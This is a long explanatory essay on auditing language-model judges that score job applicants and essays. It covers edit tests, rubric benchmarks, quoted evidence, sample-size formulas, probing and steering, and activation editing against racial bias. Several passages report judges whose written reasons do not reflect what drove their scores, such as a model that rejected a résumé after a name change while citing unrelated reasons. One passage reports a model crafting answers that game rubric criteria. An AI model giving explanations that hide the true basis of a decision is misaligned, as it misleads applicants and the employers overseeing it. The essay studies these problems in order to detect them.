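No published experiment seems to have had judge models score the same answers under different names or in different dialects, both with and without a rubric. Roy and colleagues came close by including both a rubric and a test of Indian surnames, but they tested the surnames only on overall scores from 0 to 100, which did not differ significantly between groups. The hedging experiment and the comparison of British and Indian interviews always gave the judge scoring criteria, so they show that score gaps can occur despite a rubric, but not whether the gaps would have been larger without one.

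Length is the only one of the five features with even a rough comparison between prompts with and without a rubric. Soumik's judges preferred padded answers slightly more when the prompt included a rubric, but that prompt, unlike the earlier one, also showed each pair in both orders, so the rubric may not have caused the increase.

A suitable design already exists for people. For *Can Racial Bias in Teachers’ Decisions Be Reduced?*, researchers gave 631 French teachers a student essay under a French or North African name, and decided at random whether each teacher would grade it with a rubric. Researchers could do the same with judge models and interview answers, then calculate

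effect of the rubric = gap without the rubric − gap with the rubric

Detecting that a rubric has halved a penalty would take about eight times as many pairs in each condition as detecting the penalty itself. The change is half as large as the original penalty, which multiplies the number of pairs required by four. The penalties measured with and without the rubric each have their own random error, so the variance of the difference between them is doubled, which doubles the number again. Scoring the same pairs under both conditions would reduce that number if the two errors are positively correlated.

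## Checking adherence from scores and explanations

An employer that buys a judge model usually can't examine its internals, but it can change an answer or the rubric and see what happens to the score. It can also read the explanation that comes with the score. Vendors tend to offer simpler evidence, such as a correlation with expert raters' scores, but a correlation doesn't show that the model followed the rubric.

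### Agreement with human raters

A judge and human raters can agree without following the rubric if they rely on the same proxy. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured how much agreement surface features alone can produce. Predictors that used only the surface form of two competing texts, not their content, matched 55 to 67 percent of the labels in five public collections, including 67.4 percent of the human votes in MT-Bench, a widely used set of chatbot comparisons. Random guessing would match about half.

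*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) contains an even starker example. One of its collections consists of answers to questions from a Reddit forum, some written by users and some by ChatGPT. A rule based only on whether a user or ChatGPT wrote the answer matched the human label 68.1 percent of the time. None of the judges, which included GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash, differed significantly from that rule in accuracy.

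Asking a second model to check the first doesn't help much. On essays by learners of English, the judges agreed with one another more than with human raters (average kappa 0.38 versus 0.18). The language models shared errors even with Jev, a classifier that picks from a fixed list of verdicts without writing any reasoning. When Jev was most confidently wrong, they gave the same answer 96 percent of the time, compared with about 50 percent if their errors had been independent. The instructions may explain some of this, because the judges read the researchers' versions of the rubrics and the human raters had the originals.

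Consistency is even weaker evidence of adherence. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) explains that agreement between repeated runs of one prompt measures only the random variation in the model's output. Agreement between judges also doesn't show whether a rubric is easy to exploit. In *PReMISE*, Roy, Pujari and colleagues (2026) had one model write responses that would score highly on a criterion while violating its purpose. Rewriting the criteria cut the success rate of these attacks from 46.4 to 36.0 percent, but agreement between judges barely changed (from 0.531 to 0.519).

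### Four tests on one answer

A more informative test is to change one thing and compare the new score with what the rubric requires. Chen and colleagues say a valid judge must keep its verdict when an edit doesn't affect the quality being measured, and change it when an edit does. A judge that gave every applicant a 3 would meet the first condition, so testing only style edits can't show that a judge follows the rubric.

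| Test | Calculation | Result if the judge follows the rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Change the style and keep the content | new score − original score | 0 on every criterion |
| Remove the evidence for one criterion | original score − new score | The full loss on that criterion, 0 on the others |
| Replace one criterion in the rubric | score on the new criterion | The level the answer earns on the new criterion, with no change on the others |
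| Score an empty answer and a full-mark answer | full-mark score − empty score | The whole length of the scale |

Here is an invented illustration. An applicant for a job as a shop manager describes solving a problem:

"Our bakery kept running out of bread by noon on Saturdays. I compared three months of till receipts with the baking list and found that we were using the Friday quantities. I wrote a separate list for Saturdays. Since then, we have run out only twice."

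The rubric scores three criteria (diagnosis, action and result) from 0 (absent) to 4 (specific and complete). The table gives the judge's average scores over 20 runs, with the score the rubric requires in brackets. Where an edited version changes nothing relevant, the required score is the original score.

| Version | Diagnosis | Action | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original answer | 3.8 | 3.2 | 3.4 |
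| "A" and "the" left out | 3.4 (3.8) | 2.8 (3.2) | 3.3 (3.4) |
| Last sentence removed | 3.6 (3.8) | 3.0 (3.2) | 1.7 (0) |
| "Result" replaced by "coordinating with colleagues" | 3.8 (3.8) | 3.2 (3.2) | 1.9 (0) |
| Empty answer | 0 (0) | 0 (0) | 0 (0) |
| Full-mark answer | 4.0 (4) | 3.9 (4) | 4.0 (4) |

The judge does almost perfectly on the empty and full-mark answers, as Lin's exam judges did on the blank and official answer sheets, but it fails every other test. Leaving out the articles lowers the applicant's score by 0.9 points out of 12, although the rubric doesn't mention grammar. Removing the result should lower the score on that criterion by 3.4 points but lowers it by only 1.7, so the judge is giving credit for a result the applicant no longer mentions. The removal also lowers the score on each of the other two criteria by 0.2 points, a small halo effect. The judge gives 1.9 points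 for coordinating with colleagues when the applicant describes working alone.

A third anchor, a fluent answer that says nothing relevant, would make the last test harder to pass. That answer should also score 0, but a judge that rewards polish will score it higher.

Removing evidence is the hardest edit to do well. A sentence can support two criteria, so the auditor should decide in advance which scores ought to fall. Removing a sentence also shortens the answer, and a judge that rewards length would lower its score for that reason. As a control, the auditor can remove an equally long sentence that supports none of the criteria.

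### What happens when researchers run these tests

The résumé audit *Can AI Judge You?* is the closest thing to a removal test in hiring, and its weakest judge usually failed to notice missing qualifications. Researchers have more often looked for halo without altering anything, by measuring how closely scores for different criteria rise and fall together. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), an audit of 12 judge models on student essays, the results depended on how the halo measure was calibrated. The same human raters had a halo of 0.00 to 0.26 when it was calibrated on human scores alone, and 0.36 to 0.59 when it was calibrated on human and model scores together. The first calibration made the judges look worse than some of the human raters. With the second, no judge had a stronger halo than the more halo-prone human rater on either set of essays. A removal test avoids this problem because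 it compares a judge's scores only with its own earlier scores.

Two studies changed the rubric and kept the text fixed. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) used 1,000 conversations from HealthBench, a set of medical questions for chatbots, and reversed the meaning of one criterion for each. A reply that had met the criterion should then fail it, and vice versa. The judge's verdict changed accordingly for only 16.8 percent of the replies by one model and 32.2 percent of those by another. An old, small model wrote the reversed criteria, though the researchers inspected them by hand.

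*Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* (2026) made a subtler change, keeping the description of every level but reversing the numbers. If 5 used to be the best level on a five-point scale and 1 is now the best, an auditor can convert the new scores back:

converted score = 6 − new score

If the judges followed only the rubric's definition of each score, the converted scores would match the originals apart from random variation. The researchers found larger differences, so the judges were responding partly to the numbers themselves.

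Judges don't ignore rubrics, however. *Rubrics Carry the Standard* (2026) gave the same judges the same texts with different checklists, and found that the checklist affected the verdicts more than the choice of judge did. Model-written checklists were stricter than human ones because they added requirements irrelevant to the task. The paper also cites a finding that many verdicts can be predicted from the wording of a criterion alone. A judge's scores could therefore change with the rubric even if the applicant's answers had little effect on them, so an audit should vary the answers as well as the rubric.

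### How accurately models check one criterion

Researchers can measure a judge's accuracy directly if people have already recorded whether a text meets each criterion. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) introduces RuVerBench, a benchmark of 2,458 such checks. Two-thirds concern long research reports by AI systems, and the rest transcripts of AI systems writing software. Two groups of people labelled every check independently, agreed on 90.4 percent and then resolved the rest.

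The benchmark reports balanced accuracy:

balanced accuracy = (share of met criteria judged met + share of unmet criteria judged unmet) / 2

A judge that always answered "met" would score 50 percent, regardless of how many criteria were actually met. The best models were about as accurate as the human labellers, whose accuracy was measured against the final labels. On research reports, the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, scored 94.7 percent, and the labellers averaged 94.5 percent. On software transcripts, the best model, GPT-5.4, scored 89.4 percent, and the labellers averaged 90.5 percent. Llama 3.1 8B, which appears in several of the bias experiments, scored 51.6 percent on the reports, close to guessing.

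Peng and colleagues found two main kinds of mistake. The judge sometimes accepted a partly met criterion as fully met, and sometimes added requirements that the criterion didn't contain, such as a particular wording. The second mistake is more worrying for interviews, because a judge could reject a correct explanation for being phrased in unfamiliar English.

The three leading models shared 16.1 percent of their errors on reports and 20.6 percent on software transcripts, which Peng and colleagues call surprisingly low. But if this figure is the number of errors two models share divided by the number that either made, independent models with the same published accuracy would share only roughly 4 percent on reports and 7 percent on software. Combining several models should therefore remove some mistakes, but fewer than if their errors were unrelated. Asking one model repeatedly and taking the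 majority verdict helped for the first three to five votes. More votes made little difference, because voting can't correct a mistake that the model makes every time.

*RubricEval* (Pan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports less favourable results. Its 3,486 checks on chatbots' replies are divided into an easy set and a hard set. GPT-4o's balanced accuracy falls from 84.4 percent on the easy set to 56.0 percent on the hard set, where Claude Sonnet 4.5 gets 55.7 percent and OpenAI's o3 leads with 84.8 percent. But o3 was one of the two models that decided the hard set's labels, so its lead comes partly from agreeing with itself. People who checked a sample of 160 labels from the whole benchmark agreed with 85 percent of them, so some of the other models' apparent errors may be correct verdicts.

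Both benchmarks test judgements of AI output, not of people. RuVerBench also excludes criteria that depend on subjective preference, which would rule out many qualities that interviewers score. Rao and Callison-Burch did include some writing by people, and the results depended heavily on the type of criterion. Three language models agreed with a teaching assistant on 76 to 79 percent of checks for specific points in students' chemistry answers. When they graded qualities in essays by English learners, they chose the same level as the human raters only 14 to 30 percent of the time, while an individual rater matched the others 51 percent of the time. Nearly half of the human averages fell midway between two levels and the researchers rounded them up, which probably made models that graded harshly look less accurate. Still, an employer can expect much better results from a criterion like "says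 what caused the problem" than from one like "communicates well".

An employer could build a small benchmark from its own interviews by having people record which facts each applicant stated. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* recommends measuring how often a judge wrongly accepts and wrongly rejects each item on a checklist. Comparing these rates between native and second-language speakers would show whether the judge misses correct content more often for one group. People still have to supply the labels, but deciding whether an applicant stated a fact leaves less room for prejudice than rating how well the applicant came across.

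### Making the judge quote its evidence

Some systems require the judge to support its scores with quotations. RULERS, from *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores* (Hong, Yao and colleagues, 2026), first has a model turn the rubric into a fixed checklist, typically of 20 items grouped under a few traits. The system stores this checklist and reuses it for every text, so the judge can't reinterpret the rubric for each person. The judge then reads the text as numbered sentences and gives each item 0 (absent), 1 (partly present) or 2 (clearly present). The score for a trait depends on its share of the available points:

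share = total points for the trait's items / (2 × number of items)

If a trait has five items and the text scores 2, 2, 1, 0 and 1, it earns 6 of 10 possible points, and the system converts that share (0.6) to the rubric's scale. For each trait, the judge must also give a set number of exact quotations with their sentence numbers, and software checks that each quotation appears in the sentence cited.

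Some criteria need more evidence than a short quotation. One sentence can show a grammatical error, but the development of an argument may need a passage, and tone may need several examples from across the text. RULERS has a separate rule for each of these cases. It marks judgements that a quotation can't fully support as less certain, or refers them to a person.

In tests with GPT-4o-mini on American school essays, agreement with human raters rose from 0.46 for a single overall score to 0.71 with RULERS. Part of this gain came from a final step that adjusts the scores to match 200 human-scored examples. The same step raised agreement for the single overall scores to 0.54. The quotations made little measurable difference, since removing them lowered agreement by 0.02 to 0.05 across the four datasets, about the size of the published standard errors. The final adjustment may also carry over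 any proxy that the human raters used.

A quotation is useful mainly because someone can check it. A recruiter can confirm that the words are in the transcript and judge whether they support the score, and an applicant can point out that the speech recogniser transcribed their words incorrectly.

But a correct quotation doesn't prove that the score depended on it. In the bakery example, the judge could quote the sentence about the Saturday list to support its score for action, whether or not the sentence contained "a". Both quotations would be accurate, but the scores would be 3.2 and 2.8. Quotations are also less useful for low scores, because the judge can't quote something the applicant didn't say. RULERS requires a fixed number of quotations per trait, not one per item, so many individual decisions have no quotation of their own.

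### Written reasons

A written reason can be true without having caused the score, as with the judges' complaints that hedged interview answers lacked detail. Language models generate explanations the same way they generate any other text, with no guarantee that the explanations describe how the score was produced.

In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) tested this with five small open-weight judges. They had a model write two versions of a summary with the same content, then asked each judge which was better and why. In one experiment, they rewrote one summary in a more confident tone and compared three prompts. The first asked for a verdict and a brief explanation. The second told the judge to evaluate accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency before deciding. The third required it to write notes with quotations on all four criteria, score the summaries from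 those notes alone, and then give a verdict.

| Prompt | Shift in verdicts towards the confident version (percentage points) | Explanations that reflected the confident tone |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict and explanation | 4 to 11 | 48 to 67% |
| Criteria before the verdict | 8 to 14 | 50 to 70% |
| Quoted evidence before the scores | 0 to 2 | 18 to 26% |

Naming criteria made the judges slightly more susceptible to a confident tone, perhaps because it can be mistaken for fluency or accuracy. In their explanations, the judges gave reasons that fitted the rubric, although the only intended difference was the tone.

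In another experiment, the judges received false labels for which summary a language model wrote, and then received the correct ones. They changed their verdicts 76 to 85 percent of the time with the first two prompts, and 5 to 22 percent of the time with the evidence-first prompt. That prompt looks promising, but a judge that called every pair a tie would have done perfectly on summaries with equal content. The paper gives no confidence intervals, and larger models may behave differently.

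Bueno, Bühler and colleagues (2026), in *From Scoring to Explanations*, tested whether the evidence a model names affects its score. Nine language models rated teachers' feedback in 15-minute sections of maths lessons on a scale from 1 to 7. Each model also listed the ten sentences that it considered most influential. The researchers removed these one at a time and had the model score the transcript again after each removal:

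effect of a sentence = score before removing it − score after removing it

The total change is the sum of the ten effects. It averaged 0.39 points for Qwen3 235B, the most responsive model, and ranged from 0.03 to 0.21 for the other eight. For three of the models, the researchers also tried removing random sentences of similar length, which changed scores by less than 0.1 points in total. The sentences that models named therefore had some influence, but usually not much.

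The models may still have named the right sentences. A section can contain well over a hundred sentences, so plenty of similar evidence may have remained. Removing examples of poor feedback also raises the score, which partly cancels the decreases in the average. The test would reveal more with a short interview answer in which only one sentence supports the criterion.

Asking another model whether an explanation is correct is a poor way to check whether it matches a system's real reasons. In *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026), three model judges read explanations of why a system had denied a request, and rated 84 to 89 percent of them 4 or 5 out of 5 for correctness. Their ratings barely distinguished explanations that matched the system's real reasons from those that didn't. One judge did much better when asked whether changing exactly the facts named in the explanation would get the request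 approved.

An employer can similarly test a stated reason by making the change and scoring the answer again. If the reason given for the bakery applicant's lost marks is that the answer didn't explain how the new list worked, the employer can add a sentence explaining it. If the score for action stays at 3.2, that probably wasn't why it was low.

### How many pairs a test needs

Detecting small gaps requires many pairs, and scoring the same few answers repeatedly is a poor substitute for more answers. In *Same Text, Different Filename* (Popov, 2026), three recent models rated the writing in four documents from 0 to 10, with only the filename changed, for example from "Document_from_Sergey" to "Document_from_Chen". A pilot suggested that detecting a gap of 0.1 points between two names would take 152 scores for each document under each name.

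With that many scores, Popov could measure each document's gap quite precisely, but the direction of the gap varied between documents. Gemini 4 Argon gave one document 0.24 points more under the name Chen than under Sergey, and another 0.35 points less. The average was a penalty of 0.05 points. Four documents are too few to show how the model treats documents in general, however often it scores them. Popov's second study therefore used 90 texts with 12 scores for each filename. For Claude Sonnet 5.5, only about 18 percent of the variation due to filenames was consistent across texts, compared with about 63 percent for the other two models.

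The number of answers an auditor needs depends on both kinds of variation:

variance = (spread of the gap between answers)² + 2 × (spread between runs)² / runs per version

pairs needed = 7.85 × variance / (gap to detect)²

The value 7.85 gives an 80 percent chance of detecting the gap at the usual 5 percent significance threshold. Suppose the true gap has a standard deviation of 0.3 points across answers, and repeated scores of the same answer have a standard deviation of 0.5 points.

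| Gap to detect | Pairs, one run each | Pairs, five runs each | Minimum, however many runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 points | 52 | 17 | 8 |
| 0.1 points | 464 | 150 | 71 |
| 0.05 points | 1,853 | 597 | 283 |

Detecting a gap of 0.1 points takes 928 scores with 464 pairs run once each, or 1,500 scores with 150 pairs run five times each. A scoring budget is therefore better spent on more answers than on repeated runs, although repeated runs help when suitable answers are scarce. Scoring is cheap (Popov's first study collected 10,944 scores for about $36), but writing and checking the pairs takes much more work.

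An auditor who tests five features on three criteria makes 15 comparisons. That calls for a stricter threshold, which requires about 1.8 times as many pairs. Tests that remove evidence need far fewer pairs, because the score should fall by several points. However, detecting a slight halo effect on the other criteria takes as many pairs as detecting a slight style penalty.

The auditor should decide beforehand how large a gap would matter, and report the largest gap that the data can't rule out, as Vohra and Ravikiran did for names. The auditor should also run the test through the same software as real applications. In a side check, Popov had Claude Sonnet 5.5 rate one document under a neutral filename. The average score was 3.56 through one interface, 5.57 through another, and 4.77 when the document was uploaded as a file.

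## Checking adherence inside the model

A judge's scores and explanations are only its outputs. If a vendor runs an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, researchers can also examine the computation that turns the transcript into a score.

As a language model reads, it turns each word or part of a word into a list of numbers, called activations, which it adjusts in a series of layers. After the last layer, the activations determine the probability of each possible next word, or of each digit if the prompt asks for a score. If grammar affects the score, it must also affect the activations. Probing looks for a quality such as grammar in the activations, and steering alters them to see how the output changes.

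### Reading information out of a model

To look for grammar, a researcher collects the activations for essays that people have already marked for grammar, and trains a small statistical model, called a probe, to predict the marks. The simplest kind multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results:

prediction = weight 1 × activation 1 + weight 2 × activation 2 + … + constant

If the predictions are accurate for essays the probe hasn't seen, the activations contain information about grammar or something correlated with it. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), warns that a flexible probe can also find patterns in pure noise. Researchers therefore train a second probe on randomly assigned labels and check that the first does much better.

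An accurate probe doesn't show that the model uses the information it detects. A judge's activations may reveal that a speaker comes from Glasgow, because that helps to predict the speaker's next word, without that information affecting the score. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, demonstrated this with BERT, an older model that fills in words in a text. From BERT's activations, a probe could tell whether a word began a phrase 85 percent of the time, compared with 59 percent for always giving the more common answer. The researchers then deleted this information by repeatedly training a probe and removing the part of the activations it relied on, until new probes did no better than guessing. BERT's accuracy at predicting words rose slightly, from 94.00 to 94.21 percent.

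Deleting information about detailed parts of speech, such as different types of verb, cut BERT's accuracy from 94.1 to 12.3 percent. Deleting the same amount of information at random cut it only to 56.5 percent, so BERT relied on parts of speech. Across six linguistic properties, how well a probe could read a property had almost no correlation with how much BERT needed it. A later reproduction, *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025), got broadly similar results.

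Deletion can mislead too. Barez and colleagues point out that a model may hold the same information in a second form that the deletion missed, and that the deletion may damage other information. BERT may also have finished using phrase boundaries in an earlier layer.

### Steering

Steering adds a direction to the model's activations instead of deleting one. The direction is usually the difference between the average activations for two kinds of text. Suppose activations had only two numbers, rather than hundreds or thousands, and averaged (5, 2) for well-written essays and (2, 2) for the same essays with grammatical errors. The grammar direction would be (5, 2) − (2, 2) = (3, 0). Adding it to the activations for a typical flawed essay would move them from (2, 2) to (5, 2), the average for well-written essays. If the score depends on this direction, it will rise even though the text hasn't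 changed.

### Six criteria in 25 models

Huang, Wang and Hsieh (2026), in *Inside the Scorer*, used both techniques to test whether models that score essays treat the criteria separately. They took 75 responses from BESTEP, an English test for Taiwanese college students. The responses were short factual answers (about 47 words), emails (about 117 words) and essays (about 214 words). Human raters had given each one a single overall score.

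The judges were 25 open-weight base models from 14 families. A base model has been trained to predict text but not to follow instructions, so it is a cruder judge than an employer would normally use.

Probes could predict the human scores fairly well. At the best layer, their predictions accounted for an average of 43% of the variation in scores (R²) for short answers, 63% for emails and 77% for essays. To check whether this was luck, the researchers shuffled the scores 1,000 times and repeated the analysis, correcting for choosing the best of up to 42 layers. Probes predicted the real scores better than the shuffled ones in all 25 models for essays, 22 for emails and only 9 for short answers.

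Shuffling can't rule out that the probes were partly measuring length, which is strongly related to human scores in some essay collections. The information also tended to weaken before it could affect the score, with R² typically falling by about a third by the last layer.

The researchers next looked for a direction for each of six criteria: grammar, vocabulary, cohesion, spelling and punctuation, relevance to the task, and relevance of the argument. They had Llama 3.3 70B rewrite 26 high-scoring responses into 104 versions, each worse on one criterion. For example, a version with worse grammar contains "Three tour will be give", and one with worse spelling contains "i lern knowleges". Two trained raters, who knew that each version was worse on one criterion, independently identified the right one every time. The direction for a criterion was the average difference in activations between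 the originals and the worsened versions.

In the emails and essays, the criteria had partly separate directions. Similarity, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated, was −0.10 between grammar and relevance of argument, 0.49 between grammar and vocabulary, and 0.61 between cohesion and vocabulary. In the short answers, it was 1.00 between grammar and spelling. This may be due to a fault in the test material, because the misspelled version quoted above also lost the capital letters at the start of its sentences, which a model could register as bad grammar.

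Finally, the researchers steered the models as they scored the worsened responses. They measured the expected score, which is the average of the possible scores weighted by their probabilities. If a model gives a 3 a probability of 0.2, a 4 a probability of 0.5 and a 5 a probability of 0.3, its expected score is

3 × 0.2 + 4 × 0.5 + 5 × 0.3 = 4.1

Steering along five of the six directions raised the expected score of responses that had been made worse on the same criterion, by 0.17 to 0.36 points on average. The sixth, relevance of argument, had no detectable effect. But the matching direction raised scores by only 0.0074 points more than a mismatched one (95 percent confidence interval 0.0036 to 0.0117), about 2 percent of the effect. When an essay had bad grammar, steering towards better vocabulary raised its score almost as much as steering towards better grammar.

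Each direction came from only 5 to 12 pairs of texts, so some were imprecise, which could have hidden a larger advantage for the matching direction. But even among the quarter of directions measured most reliably, the matching direction raised scores by 0.67 points and a mismatched one by 0.61, a difference of only 0.06. In the seven models whose scores agreed best with human scores, the advantage was only 0.011 points.

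Spelling and punctuation had the strongest effect of the six. A direction based on the human raters' overall scores had a weaker effect, raising the models' scores by 0.13 points on average. Huang and colleagues suggest that the models may rely more on surface language than on the broader quality that the probes detected. If so, second-language writers would be at a disadvantage. The evidence is thin, though, because only the short answers had a spelling criterion and its direction came from five responses. In a spoken interview, the spelling comes from the speech recogniser rather than the speaker.

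### Merged criteria, human halo or simple addition

Huang and colleagues offer two explanations for the steering result. The models may merge criteria that the test keeps separate, in which case six scores from such a judge might be six versions of one general impression. Or the models may reproduce a halo effect in human marking. Comparing the models' scores with human scores for each criterion could help distinguish these explanations, but the 75 responses have only overall human scores.

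There is also a third possibility, which the experiment doesn't rule out. The researchers measured a single overall score, and a judge could keep its criteria completely separate and still show no advantage for the matching direction. Suppose a judge simply adds a mark for grammar to a mark for vocabulary, and an essay with worsened grammar gets 2 and 4:

one more point for grammar: 3 + 4 = 7

one more point for vocabulary: 2 + 5 = 7

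The two changes have the same effect on the total, even though the judge never confuses grammar with vocabulary. The matching direction would have an advantage only if the marks interacted, for example if vocabulary was already at its maximum or the weakest criterion limited the total.

In one of the study's checks, the researchers removed the component that all the directions shared, and the remainders no longer raised the score, whether they matched or not. This doesn't settle the objection, because the judge that adds two marks could produce the same result. Its two directions share an equal increase in both marks. Removing that from a one-point increase in grammar leaves half a point more for grammar and half a point less for vocabulary, which cancel out in the total.

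A better test would ask the judge for a separate score on each criterion. If steering towards better grammar raised only the grammar score, the model would have separate controls. If it raised all six scores, the judge would have an internal halo effect. Until someone runs this test, the study is good evidence that a readable score doesn't guarantee separate control of the criteria, but not that the models lack such control.

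The result may not apply to the judges that employers use. The largest model had 10.31 billion parameters, and the models' own scores correlated only modestly with the human ones (median 0.41). The technique also requires access to activations, which customers of a commercial model don't normally have. For the same reason, *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026), a study of bias in judge models, analyses the activations of three open models with 8 to 14 billion parameters.

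### Editing out race and gender

A judge needs to use grammar or argument when the rubric includes them, but it has no legitimate use for an applicant's race. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) tried to remove race and gender from the model's activations before they could affect a hiring decision.

The researchers first showed that the usual audits missed a problem. Models read real résumés from information technology workers, with names and pronouns changed to suggest a Black or white man or woman, and decided whether to offer an interview. Every prompt contained one of four instructions against discrimination. With only a basic prompt, the gaps between groups were small. The researchers then added the employer's name, the job's location and a description of the company's culture from its careers page. When these details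 described Meta, every model offered interviews to Black candidates more often than to white candidates, by up to 12 percentage points on average, and women usually got more offers than men.

The passages on diversity in Meta's description weren't the main cause of the gaps. In three commercial models, the gaps were about as large after the researchers deleted those passages. When the prompt included Meta's details, asking for brief reasoning removed the racial gap, but a gap returned when the prompt also said that only the top 10 percent of candidates should get an interview.

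The models' explanations did not reveal the problem. For 63 résumés, Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when the name suggested a different race or gender, but its reasoning never mentioned either. It accepted one résumé under the name Tamika Williams, and its stated reason was that the candidate's skills were transferable from government work. It rejected the same résumé under the name Todd Baker, and one stated reason was that most of the experience was in government and the military.

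To edit the activations of four open-weight models, Karvonen and Marks found a race direction and a gender direction from a separate set of invented scenarios. They then calculated the midpoint between the two groups along each direction, and moved every activation to that midpoint at every layer:

edited activations = original activations − (position along the direction − midpoint) × direction

Suppose texts about white people average 2 along the race direction and texts about Black people average 6. Résumés at 2.5 and 5.5 both move to the midpoint, 4, so this direction no longer distinguishes them in the later layers. In early trials, the researchers set the position to zero instead, which damaged the Gemma 3 models so badly that they stopped giving valid answers.

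The table shows how far Black names were ahead of white names, in percentage points, averaged over the four instructions. A minus sign means white names were ahead. The last column shows the change in accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects.

| Model | Basic prompt | With Meta's details | After editing | Change in MMLU accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 1.9 | 11.6 | −0.6 | −0.1 |
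| Gemma 3 12B | −0.7 | 10.3 | 0.2 | −3.7 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.5 | 3.8 | 0.5 | −1.1 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.5 | 2.1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

The editing removed nearly all of the average racial gap and reduced the largest gender gap, in Mistral, from 6.8 points to 2.4. These figures are averages over four prompts, but an employer would use only one. With one prompt, the edited Gemma 3 12B favoured women by 5.4 points, and with another it favoured men by 3.2. These gaps mostly cancel out in the average. Some of the variation may be chance, since there were only 111 résumés.

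The editing also changed how strict some models were. Gemma 3 12B accepted 48 percent of candidates with white names and 59 percent of those with Black names before the editing, and 67 percent of both afterwards. Karvonen and Marks attribute such shifts mainly to the correction of bias, but that doesn't explain why both groups ended up with a higher acceptance rate than the favoured group had before, so the editing must have changed something else that affected the decision. MMLU doesn't measure whether the edited model still picks the better candidates, so an employer would need to check that separately.

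More encouragingly, editing the models also reduced bias linked to college affiliations. The researchers removed names from the résumés and added membership of an alumni network at either a historically Black institution, such as Howard University, or a mostly white one, such as Georgetown. The original models favoured the Black institutions by 2.3 to 7.6 points on average. After editing, the largest average gap favouring either group was 2.1 points, even though the directions used for editing came from different material. This addresses a weakness of anonymised résumés, which can still reveal race through such details.

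The same method might not work for dialect, because a model can mark down unfamiliar grammar without inferring the speaker's race. Hesitant phrasing and length are harder still to correct for. They are sometimes evidence of what an applicant knows, so removing the directions that represent them could remove part of what the employer wants to measure.

### Separating the parts by design

A developer can build separate controls into the scoring system instead of looking for them inside a model. This idea is older than language models. *Interpretable, Fairly Evaluated Automated L2 Speaking Assessment that Beats the Single-Human Ceiling* describes SpeechRater, a system from the testing company ETS that scores speech with a weighted sum of features such as fluency, pronunciation, vocabulary and grammar.

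The Duolingo English Test, which many universities accept as proof of English proficiency, applies the same principle with newer tools. In its technical manual, Duolingo (2025) divides the assessment of open-ended answers into parts and gives an example of what its software measures for each:

| Part of the score | Example of a measure |
|---|---|
| Content | How close the answer's meaning is to the question's |
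| Coherence | A language model's rating from 0 to 6 |
| Vocabulary | Share of advanced words |
| Grammar | Complexity of sentence structure |
| Fluency (speaking only) | Words per second |
| Pronunciation (speaking only) | The speech recogniser's confidence in its transcription |

According to Huang and colleagues, a rating from a language model can affect the overall score only through the part it belongs to. Suppose, for illustration, that coherence makes up a quarter of a writing score. If missing articles lower the model's coherence rating from 5 to 4, the writer loses

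1/6 × 1/4 = 4 percent of full marks

The model's rating can take away at most a quarter of the writer's marks, however strongly the model reacts to the missing articles. An auditor can also see which part of the score fell. A model that gives one overall score has neither safeguard.

Scoring parts separately limits the damage from a proxy, but a part can still measure something other than what it is named for. *Feature-Based Explainability of Transformer Scoring Models* (2026) examined models that scored the conventions of writing, such as grammar and mechanics. It found that their scores were more closely related to cohesion, completeness and general quality than a direct reading of the rubric would suggest. The models may have relied on broad qualities that tend to accompany good grammar, though the paper cautions that this doesn't make the scores invalid.

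Some of Duolingo's simpler measures could also act as proxies. A speech recogniser may assign lower confidence to speech in an accent that was rare in its training data, which would lower the pronunciation score even if a human listener would understand every word.

Duolingo's evidence that its system follows the intended criteria is weaker than the system's design. The system's scores correlate with human ratings at 0.84 for speaking and 0.85 for writing, nearly as strongly as human raters' scores correlate with each other. Duolingo concludes in its manual that the software gives each quality the same weight as the raters do. But the scores could also agree because the software and the raters respond to the same proxies for those qualities. Duolingo's *Scoring Guide for Teachers* (2026) says that the AI agrees with humans about 85 percent of the time, which looks like a correlation misreported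 as a percentage.

An employer could use the same design for interviews. It would ask a model, in separate requests, whether the applicant stated each required fact, and a fixed formula would turn the answers into a score. The employer could then run a paired test on each part. It would have to decide in advance what the parts are and how much each counts, which is much easier for solving a technical problem than for a quality like leadership.

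## Evidence from real applicants and what the law requires

Researchers can find what changes a score by editing an answer or a model's activations, but to learn whether people who score higher do better at work, they need real applicants and a record of what happened to them afterwards. Two large field experiments have both, although neither used a prompted judge model to score anyone.

### An AI interviewer with human judges

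For *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel (2025) worked with a recruitment company that hires customer service staff in the Philippines for American and European clients. Of the 70,884 applications the company received between March and June 2025, 67,056 were eligible. The researchers randomly assigned 40,103 of these to an AI interviewer, 13,557 to a human recruiter, and 13,396 to a choice between the two.

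The human and AI interviewers followed the same guide and could adapt their follow-up questions. The AI said at the start that it was an AI and that a human would make the decision. Whether a person or the AI had asked the questions, a recruiter then reviewed the interview, along with a test of English and reasoning, and decided whether to make an offer.

| Outcome, as a share of all applicants | Human interviewer | AI interviewer | Relative increase |
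|---|---|---|---|
| Received an offer | 8.70% | 9.73% | 12% |
| Started the job | 5.63% | 6.62% | 18% |
| Still employed after a month | 4.62% | 5.42% | 17% |

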